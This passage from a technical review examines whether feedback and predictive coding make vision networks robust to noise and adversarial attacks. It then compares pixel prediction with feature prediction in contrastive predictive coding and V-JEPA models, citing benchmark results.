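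For example, suppose a unit's feedforward drive and its activity after the first pass are both 10, the prediction from above is 4, and g is 20. The new activity is 8 + 0.4 + 1 − 0.2 = 9.2. If the other values stay fixed, the unit settles at 9.11. The next table shows where it would settle without some of the terms.

| Term removed | Activity settles at | Kind of network that remains |
|---|---|---|
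| None | 9.11 | The full model |
| Feedback (λ = 0) | 9.75 | Feedforward with error correction |
| Error correction (α = 0) | 9.33 | Two-way network without error correction |
| Feedback and error correction | 10 | Ordinary feedforward network |
| Feedforward drive (β = 0) | 2 | Rao and Ballard's scheme |

The last case is artificial because g would change as the activity fell, but it shows how much the model depends on the feedforward drive. In Rao and Ballard's scheme, information about the picture travels upward only as errors, whereas in this model it travels mostly as ordinary activity, with small corrections from the errors. Choksi and colleagues found that the feedforward term made training more stable. They did not report how removing each term changes accuracy under noise, so we can't tell from their results whether the top-down prediction or the error correction contributes more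 to robustness.

The memory term mainly affects how fast a unit settles, and it lets small corrections build up over several cycles. In the lowest block of VGG16, Choksi and colleagues later lowered β to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, leaving 0.75 for memory. With these values, the unit in the example would settle at 8, more than twice as far from its feedforward value as before.

### Noise and other corruptions

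Choksi and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the ImageNet test pictures and compared accuracy before any feedback with accuracy after 15 cycles:

| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16, no feedback | VGG16, 15 cycles | EfficientNetB0, no feedback | EfficientNetB0, 15 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
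| 1 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

Feedback helped both networks under heavy noise. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, for EfficientNetB0 at the highest noise level. But the same network lost 1.9 points on clean images and 1.4 at the lowest noise level.

The choice of feedforward network also mattered much more than the feedback. At each noise level, EfficientNetB0 without feedback was far more accurate than VGG16 with it. Fifteen cycles take many times the computation of a single pass. A natural control would be to use the same computation for a larger feedforward network, or for a separate network that removes noise before classification.

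Choksi and colleagues suggest that feedback moves a noisy picture's representation closer to the clean picture's, because the feedback connections were trained only on clean pictures and so should be poor at reproducing noise. In both networks, the representations of noisy and clean pictures became more alike over the cycles in every block. The reconstructed pictures also got closer to the clean originals, but the size of this improvement did not correspond well to the gain in accuracy. At the highest noise level in the table, VGG16's reconstruction error fell by 6% and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points, while EfficientNetB0's error fell by less than 1% and its accuracy rose by 6.6 points. The changes in the higher blocks are probably more important than the cleaner picture.

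Choksi and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. With the original settings, feedback reduced errors on four kinds of noise but did not improve the average over all 19. They then adjusted β and λ using pictures with Gaussian noise, and the average improved for both networks. This is encouraging because settings chosen for one corruption helped with others. But the tuning gave the feedback networks some information about noise that the feedforward networks never had.

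Data augmentation gives a network such information directly by training it on altered copies of its pictures. Choksi and colleagues added feedback to a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust because its training had included adversarial pictures, and its average error on ImageNet-C fell further. Feedback may therefore help even after such training, but the study did not compare feedback with augmentation on equal terms and does not show that feedback could replace such training.

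### How much feedback is best?

The losses on clean pictures suggest that the best amount of feedback depends on the picture. To test this, Alamia, Choksi and Mozafari (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, optimised the strength of each term for different kinds and levels of noise in a three-layer convolutional network, ResNet18 and EfficientNetB0. The networks relied more on top-down predictions as the noise increased. In the deeper networks, this was clearest in the lower layers, which are closest to the noisy input.

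A Kalman filter behaves in the same way, but it receives an estimate of the noise, whereas these networks apply the same settings to every picture. A network would need to estimate how noisy each picture is and adjust its feedback accordingly. This matters particularly for ResNets. Choksi and colleagues report that feedback always made them more robust to noise if the settings could differ for each kind of noise, but that it was hard to find one group of settings that worked for every kind.

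### Attacks on networks with feedback

Adversarial attacks are a harder test than random noise, provided they take the feedback into account. Choksi and colleagues attacked their networks at different numbers of cycles, using 1,000 pictures that the network classified correctly at every cycle and trying to make it give each one a particular wrong label. On average the attacks succeeded less often as the number of cycles grew, although the trend reversed for a few sizes of attack. Two of the attacks used derivatives. The third, HopSkipJump, uses only the network's decisions, so it works even when derivatives are hard to compute. It also became less successful, which is good evidence that the gain is real, but the researchers tried it on only 100 pictures and one of the two networks. The gain was small, since attackers needed only slightly larger changes to fool the network. Choksi and colleagues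 say that their networks remain far less robust than those with the best defences, which rely on adversarial training (training on attacked pictures).

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built the feedback into the classifier from the start. Their network, CNN-F, predicts a label, then uses a generative model to produce the features that a picture with that label should have. It moves its current features part of the way toward the generated ones and predicts the label again. The feedback also changes what the forward units respond to. Where the feedback is negative, for example, a pooling unit passes on the smallest value in its region rather than the largest. This process is meant to make the label, features and hidden variables consistent with one another. Training rewards correct labels and accurate reconstructions at every cycle.

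On Fashion-MNIST, a small CNN-F resisted adversarial attacks better than an ordinary convolutional network, though neither had trained on adversarial images. Running more feedback cycles at test time corrected more of the CNN-F's mistakes, especially when the attack was large. Since its weights stayed the same regardless of the number of cycles, at least some of the robustness came from the feedback.

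Huang and colleagues attacked both the first output and the last, computing derivatives through all the cycles for the latter. They reported results for the stronger attack, which was the one on the first output. This is a warning sign because the last output decides the label, so an ideal attack on it would be at least as damaging. They attribute the weakness of the last-output attack to the number of steps and to operations whose derivatives they had to approximate. A better attack on the whole network might therefore succeed more often, and the true robustness may be lower than reported. Adversarial training made CNN-F even more robust on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so feedback did not make such training unnecessary here either.

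### A predictive coding network as a filter

In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) put a true PCN, trained with local learning, before an ordinary classifier as a separate stage. The PCN first settles with its input fixed at the attacked image. They then release the input, so the pixels can change to lower the energy, and pass the altered image to the classifier. This stage requires no information about how the classifier works.

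The strongest results were against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Among handwritten digits on which the attack had fooled a convolutional classifier, filtering restored the right answer for 84% of those the PCN could recognise before the attack and 57% of the rest. The PCN's accuracy was low, at 74% on ordinary digits and 23% on CIFAR-10, partly because it had trained on only a tenth of the images.

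The filter was much less effective against the other three attacks, which change pixel values in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10 pictures that the PCN recognised, filtering reduced the convolutional classifier's error rate under these attacks from 76% to 53%. On digits that the PCN did not recognise, the error rate stayed at about 37%. Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the defence as ineffective against these attacks.

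A simple explanation for why the filter works is that the smallest change that fools the classifier barely moves a picture across the boundary between two labels, so many slight alterations would undo it. Blurring the attacked pictures also helped, though usually less than the PCN did. The filter probably does not work by recognising the object and restoring its proper appearance, because against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 it reduced the classifier's errors from 100% to 8% on pictures that the PCN itself misclassified.

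The attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the PCN could search for image changes that survive its filtering, but Ganjidoost and Orchard did not test this. They note that adversarial training can bring a digit classifier to about 94% accuracy against one of the simpler attacks. Comparing adversarial training with the PCN would require an attack on the PCN and classifier together.

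### Can learning with feedback make the weights more robust?

Training with feedback could also produce weights that make a network more robust even in a single forward pass. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence of this from a convolutional network with added feedback between neighbouring stages and horizontal connections within them. Further training with these connections made the network more robust to noise and to objects that hide part of the picture. The patterns representing recognisable parts of objects stayed the same in the feedforward representation, but more pictures produced them, including corrupted ones. The horizontal connections may account for some of the improvement.

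For PCNs, the argument is mostly theoretical. Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, argue that predictive coding makes training more stable. The energy is the ordinary loss plus the errors in the hidden layers, and they treat the second part as a force that dampens abrupt changes. If something moves the weights by a small amount ΔW from their best values W*, their theorem limits how far away the weights can remain after a time t:

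‖W(t) − W*‖ ≤ Ce^(−λt)‖ΔW‖ + O(ε)

C and λ are positive constants that depend on the network, and O(ε) is a remainder that grows with the size of the disturbance. The first term shrinks exponentially, so the weights return close to W*.

The theorem requires strong assumptions. The activation function and its derivatives must change smoothly, which excludes ReLU, the most common choice. The loss and the hidden errors must also reach their minimum at a single point. Even the three-unit chain used earlier doesn't meet this condition. With an input of 1 and a target of 2, any two weights whose product is 2 fit perfectly. If a disturbance moves the weights from 1.41 and 1.41 to 1.5 and 1.33, the error is still almost zero, so they don't return to their earlier values.

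The theorem also describes disturbances to the weights during training, whereas the tests above disturbed the picture. Mali and colleagues conclude that PCNs are robust to changes in the input as well, but their experiments measured accuracy and training speed, and none used corrupted or attacked pictures. Predictive coding reached its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 62 passes through the data, compared with 74 for backpropagation, and the final accuracies were almost the same.

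Innocenti proved a more limited result about noisy weights. In a linear network with one hidden unit, the energy after settling is flatter around its minima than the ordinary loss, so a small change to the weights raises it less. In the three-unit chain, if both weights are 1.41 and the first rises by 0.1, the output becomes 2.14 and the loss is 0.01. The energy after settling is the loss divided by 1 + 1.41² = 3, or 0.0033.

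This flatness is in the quantity that training minimises. The network's output is still 0.14 too high in both cases, so the disturbance does the same damage to a forward pass. During training, the flatter energy makes the corrective update after a disturbance smaller. At the same learning rate, the weights would return to a good solution about three times more slowly than with backpropagation. Mali and colleagues have a theorem that predictive coding converges faster, but this example falls outside its assumptions, and the conclusion does not hold here.

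### Retraining when the pictures change

A network can also cope with new conditions by learning from them. In *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, Cardoni and Leroux (2025) trained networks by backpropagation, then continued training them by predictive coding on altered images. The method is intended for small devices whose cameras drift or move to a new place, where predictive coding's local updates might save energy.

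The pictures were turned upside down, rotated by 20 degrees or given slight random noise. On upside-down CIFAR-10 pictures, a five-layer network reached 87.7% accuracy after adapting by predictive coding and 87.2% after adapting by backpropagation. A new network trained by backpropagation on the altered pictures reached 88.2%. Predictive coding also did at least as well as backpropagation when the five-layer network adapted to rotation and noise, but it fell behind as the networks got deeper.

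Adaptation by predictive coding was also faster for the convolutional networks, taking about half as long per pass through the data, even though settling the activities adds work to every update. The two methods ran in different software libraries on a graphics processor, which may account for much of the difference. For a small fully connected network, predictive coding was 56% slower.

Adapting this way differs from robustness because the network needs new training before it can handle the new conditions. Cardoni and Leroux retrained the network on the whole altered training set, with a correct label for every picture. A device in the field would rarely have those labels, and Cardoni and Leroux name learning without them as a next step.

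## Does predicting features teach more than predicting pixels?

PredNet copied or blurred whatever it could not predict, and its features held little information about what people in a video were doing. Pixels may be the wrong thing to predict. Since 2018, many researchers have instead trained networks to predict features, meaning the activity an encoder network produces for the missing part of the input.

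### Why pixel error blurs the future

Suppose a pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A prediction of p has an expected squared error of ½p² + ½(1 − p)². This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a prediction of 0 or 1. If a white ball is equally likely to appear in either of two places, the best prediction is therefore a grey ball in both, an image that can't occur. Minimising absolute error, as PredNet does, can instead make the ball vanish. If there are three equally likely places, each is dark two times out of three, so the best prediction is black everywhere.

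A better architecture doesn't remove this problem. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) describes a network that predicts each frame first at low resolution and then in finer detail, and reports that this multi-scale design alone leaves the predictions blurry.

The other objection to predicting pixels is that it uses capacity on unimportant detail. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-JEPA 2* that pixel prediction emphasises details such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field, when the path of a moving object matters more. Purely random detail may not use much capacity, since nothing the network could learn would reduce the error. Predictable but unimportant detail, such as the texture of a wall, probably uses more, because the network has to carry it over from frame to frame.

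A diffusion model avoids the blur by sampling one possible future, but sampling does not answer the objection about capacity.

### Contrastive predictive coding

Van den Oord and colleagues addressed both problems in 2018 with contrastive predictive coding. An encoder turns each short piece of the input, xₜ, into a list of features, zₜ. A recurrent network then summarises all the features so far in a context, cₜ. To predict k steps ahead, the network gives each candidate future x a score:

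fₖ(x, cₜ) = exp(zᵀWₖcₜ)

Here z holds the candidate's features, and Wₖ is a matrix of weights learned for that number of steps. One candidate is the true future and the rest are false ones taken from elsewhere in the data. The contrastive loss is

L = −ln [fₖ(true future, cₜ) / Σ fₖ(candidate, cₜ)]

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one. If the true future scores 6 and three false ones score 2, 1 and 1, the fraction is 6/10 and the loss is 0.51. Guessing among four candidates would give a loss of 1.39.

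If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before, encoding its value doesn't help the network pick out the true future, so the encoder can leave it out.

The information the encoder keeps depends on how hard it is to tell the true future from the false candidates. In tests on speech, when the network predicted only two 10-millisecond steps ahead, a linear readout identified 28.5% of speech sounds, barely more than with an untrained network. Predicting 12 steps ahead raised this to 64.6%. Neighbouring moments of speech are so alike that the network can match them without representing which sound the speaker is making. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.3% when the false candidates came only from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, probably because the voice alone was often enough to rule them out.

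The features also identified the speaker, out of 251 people, with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network of the same design trained on labels. This gap is much smaller than the one for speech sounds. For still pictures, the network predicted the features of lower rows of patches from those above. A linear readout then named 48.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, 9 percentage points more than the best earlier method without labels. That was a large advance in 2018, but it is far below what label-free networks achieve now.

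Van den Oord and colleagues cite Rao and Ballard as an inspiration for contrastive predictive coding, and both models learn without labels by predicting. Rao and Ballard's second level also predicted features, since it predicted the first level's activities. But contrastive predictive coding has no error units or top-down feedback. Its layers pass ordinary activity upward, the error is computed only in the loss, and backpropagation trains the whole network at once.

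### Predicting hidden features without false candidates

In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict features directly. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, Meta's version for video. V-JEPA divides a clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides many of them. An encoder computes features from the visible blocks. A predictor network uses these features and the positions of the hidden blocks to predict the hidden blocks' features. The targets come from a second encoder that processes the complete clip. The loss is the average absolute difference between predicted and target features.

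The loss on this task would be zero if both encoders gave the same output for every video, because the predictor could match it perfectly. Researchers call this trivial solution collapse. Rao and Ballard's model avoided this because its level-1 activities also had to reproduce the image, but V-JEPA isn't trained to reconstruct the video.

V-JEPA uses two measures against collapse. First, training adjusts only the prediction to match the target, so the two can't simply move toward each other. Second, the target encoder's weights follow a slow running average of the main encoder's weights. With a typical setting, if a weight is 2 in the main encoder and 1 in the target encoder, the next update moves the target's weight to 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 = 1.002.

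These measures make collapse less likely but don't rule it out. Kosova and Croce (2026), in *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, found training unstable when they hid about 90% of each frame, so they had to reduce this to about 50%. A more direct remedy is to add a loss term that penalizes features for varying too little across inputs.

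Predicting features also doesn't remove averaging. If a ball may go left or right and the encoder represents its position, the predictor still has to output a single list of numbers to cover both cases. *VJEPA* (2026), a probabilistic variant not to be confused with V-JEPA, therefore predicts a distribution over future features.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes JEP-AV, Meta's latest successor. Its target encoder compares each hidden part with a set of learned prototypes and assigns a probability to each prototype. The main network predicts these probabilities, so in principle it can give half the probability to "left" and half to "right" without blending them. One added term in the loss favours definite assignments and another favours using all the prototypes equally, so a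 constant output scores badly. The team trained JEP-AV and two V-JEPA designs on the same videos without sound, and JEP-AV did better on most tests, by up to 2.3 percentage points on Something-Something.

### How the features compare with those learned from labels and captions

V-JEPA 2 has up to a billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of video. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) introduced a larger version in *V-JEPA 2.1* and compared it with other networks. They froze each encoder and trained a small transformer on its features to classify actions or objects. This readout is more powerful than a linear one.

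| Encoder | What it learned from | Something-Something | Kinetics | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Features of hidden parts | 77.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of hidden parts | 77.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| InternVideo2 | Mainly matching videos with text | 69.7% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Perception Encoder | Matching images with text | 55.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching images with text | 49.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
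| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 70.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels of hidden parts | 56.1% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

Feature prediction has a clear lead on Something-Something, where the readout has to use motion. PredNet+ reached only 28.2% on such clips, but it was also a far smaller network. Networks trained with text do slightly better on Kinetics and ImageNet, where a single frame is often enough to answer correctly. Text also helps more when all the network's weights are trained on the task. InternVideo2 reached 77.5% on Something-Something with this full fine-tuning, almost the same as V-JEPA 2.1 reached with its encoder frozen.

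Assran and colleagues warn that such encoders are not directly comparable because they were trained on different data. V-JEPA 2.1 took 17% of its training clips from Something-Something itself, without the labels. This could give it an advantage over encoders that had never seen such videos.

Another test is to name an action one second before it begins. On videos of people cooking, V-JEPA 2 had the right action among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types. The best earlier system, built for this task around a language model with eight billion weights, reached 27.6%. V-JEPA 2.1 raised the score to 40.8%.

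### Detecting impossible events

The most direct case for predicting features instead of pixels comes from a test psychologists developed for infants. If a ball rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, infants tend to look longer, apparently because they expected the ball to be there. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed V-JEPA matched pairs of videos in which only one video contained a physically impossible event. At each moment, V-JEPA predicted the features of the coming frames, and its "surprise" was the difference between the predicted and actual features. It passed if its average surprise was higher for the impossible video.

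V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give 50% on each. VideoMAEv2, which predicts hidden pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models of the time, which were prompted to pick the impossible video.

V-JEPA did best on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. It was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting objects that changed colour, passed through each other or failed to react to a collision. The differences in surprise were also small. On IntPhys, average surprise was about 0.57 for an impossible video and only about 0.008 lower for the matching possible video. Such a small difference is still usable because the paired videos are otherwise the same.

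The 98% now looks too high. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the way IntPhys rendered its videos gave networks a shortcut, so they rebuilt the benchmark without it. Their feature-predicting model scored 70.8% on the new version, on par with the best models they tested, including V-JEPA 2. This is still well above chance, but much of the earlier score probably came from the shortcut. A fair comparison of feature and pixel prediction would need the rebuilt videos.

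A low score for VideoMAEv2 also doesn't show that its features lack information about objects. The test measures errors in the model's predicted pixels, and a vanished ball may change those errors less than an unpredictable texture does. A readout from the model's internal features might detect the impossible event even when the pixel errors don't reveal it.

Newer language models have also caught up with models that predict features on a related test. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model has to match a video with the right sound, for example by counting drum strikes. On the tasks that require no other context, JEP-AV averaged 65.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.3%, and people averaged 94.8%. Predicting features is therefore not the only way to acquire this kind of knowledge, and neither approach is close to human performance.

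### Is the target responsible, or the scale and the data?

V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 differ in their training videos and many details besides the prediction target. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* by comparing encoders of the same size, with the same readout, on damaged versions of Something-Something videos. V-JEPA 2.1 lost accuracy more slowly than VideoMAEv2 as noise, blur and other corruptions increased. When a video ran backwards, the V-JEPA networks were also more likely to give the opposite action, such as "pulling" for "pushing". V-JEPA scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 on a measure of this. TimeSformer, a network trained on the action labels, was competitive on clean videos but less robust to corruption and missing parts.

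Alrasheed and colleagues also tested whether scale could explain the advantage. The first V-JEPA, trained on about a tenth as much data as V-JEPA 2, came close to it on these tests. Assran and colleagues also found that increasing the data from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point to the average over six tasks, and that making the model three times as large added 1.5. These gains are much smaller than V-JEPA's lead over VideoMAEv2 on Something-Something.

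The kind of video can matter more than the amount. Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on three datasets separately. It detected impossible events barely better than chance after training on Something-Something, and did best after training on instructional videos. With only 128 hours of instructional video, it still scored above 70% on every property they tested on IntPhys, although the rendering shortcut may have raised these scores too. VideoMAEv2 learned from a different mixture of videos, so we can't attribute its low scores to predicting pixels alone.

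Kosova and Croce ran a more controlled comparison by training two small encoders with the same architecture on the same videos of a simulated walking figure. One learned to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict hidden features, as in V-JEPA.

| Measure | Pixel reconstruction | Feature prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of body position and speed (r²) | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Linear readout of the figure's next action (r²) | 0.44 | 0.23 |
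| Growth in error over a long forecast | 8.0 times | 6.5 times |

The pixel encoder kept more information about the body. For the last row, Kosova and Croce trained another network to predict each encoder's next features, then fed its predictions back in as input. Its error grew less with the feature-predicting encoder, which was also less sensitive to noise in the pictures. A network that discards detail may therefore forecast further ahead but lose information that another task needs.

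The comparison used one simple environment, and the two encoders differed in more than their targets. The pixel encoder received the whole clip and reproduced it, while the feature encoder had to predict parts that were hidden from it. Some of the difference in results may come from hiding parts of the clip. Training a third encoder to predict hidden pixels would separate this effect from that of predicting features. Kosova and Croce also cite Yeom and colleagues (2026), who attribute most of the benefit of such encoders for recognising actions simply to training on video, and only a modest part to predicting features.

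Large generative models are further evidence that a model can learn a lot by predicting pixels. Meta's planning experiments compared feature prediction with models that generate images or video. These generators usually work on a compressed code that a decoder can turn back into a picture, so they still have to represent its appearance. Mur-Labadia and colleagues planned robot routes with one such generator and with a similar model that predicts V-JEPA 2.1's features. The average error in the planned path was almost the same, at 3.03 with the generator and 2.98 with the features. The main benefit of the features was speed, as planning took 10.6 seconds with them and 103.2 with the generator.

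Villar-Corrales and colleagues found a similar result in simulated houses. For goals four seconds ahead, a large image generator succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for a smaller model using V-JEPA 2.1's features. But their own feature-predicting planner, which also learned from sound, succeeded 76.6% of the time, and its lead grew for more distant goals.

Predicting features worked much better than generating video for controlling a robot arm. Assran and colleagues compared a planner built on V-JEPA 2, which predicts features, with one built on Cosmos, a large video generator. Both usually moved the arm to a target. The V-JEPA 2 planner also picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of attempts, which the Cosmos planner never did. There were only ten attempts at each task. The Cosmos planner took four minutes to choose each action, while the V-JEPA 2 planner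 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. The gap in success might be smaller if both considered the same number of options, but it would probably be at least as large if both had the same computing time.

Generators can thus learn enough about a scene to steer through it, although this takes a lot of compute. Garrido and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that existing video generators had learned physics incompletely, and noted that the most advanced ones were hard to test rigorously because they were proprietary. The evidence so far favours predicting features for recognising motion, for robustness and for planning with little compute. But it does not show that a pixel-trained model of the same size, trained on the same videos, would fail to learn the same things.

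### How much credit belongs to predictive coding?

Garrido and colleagues describe V-JEPA's training as "akin to predictive coding", and Assran and colleagues cite Rao and Ballard. V-JEPA resembles predictive coding in its objective, but it has no error units. Researchers calculate its surprise from outside the network, which doesn't use it to revise its features. Backpropagation sets all the weights of the main encoder and the predictor. V-JEPA's success is therefore not evidence for passing errors between layers or for local learning.

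V-JEPA's training objective also differs from predicting the future. Training hides the same region in every frame, and the network fills it in using visible parts from before, during and after any given moment. The network didn't need training in forward prediction to reach its scores on IntPhys. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each clip, so that it had to predict forward, its scores were slightly worse.

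V-JEPA 2.1 comes closer to the older theory because its loss includes prediction errors at several layers of the encoder. V-JEPA 2 was poor at representing where things are because it had to predict only the hidden regions. Applying the loss to the visible regions as well fixed much of this, but lowered accuracy on Something-Something from 72.8% to 62.5%. Adding prediction errors at three intermediate layers brought it back up to 72.1%. In PredNet, by contrast, penalising errors in the higher layers made pixel predictions worse. Penalising errors at several layers may help V-JEPA 2.1 because its goal is a useful representation at every depth, whereas PredNet's higher layers only had to support one prediction at the lowest layer.

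But V-JEPA 2.1 uses a single predictor at the top to estimate the features of all the chosen layers, whereas each layer in Rao and Ballard's model predicts the layer below. Derivatives from every error also pass back through the whole encoder. The Predictive Brain Networks came closer to the theory by blocking derivatives between levels, and two versions also passed errors upward. A similar experiment on V-JEPA, with the same videos and target, could show whether error units or local learning add anything to feature prediction.
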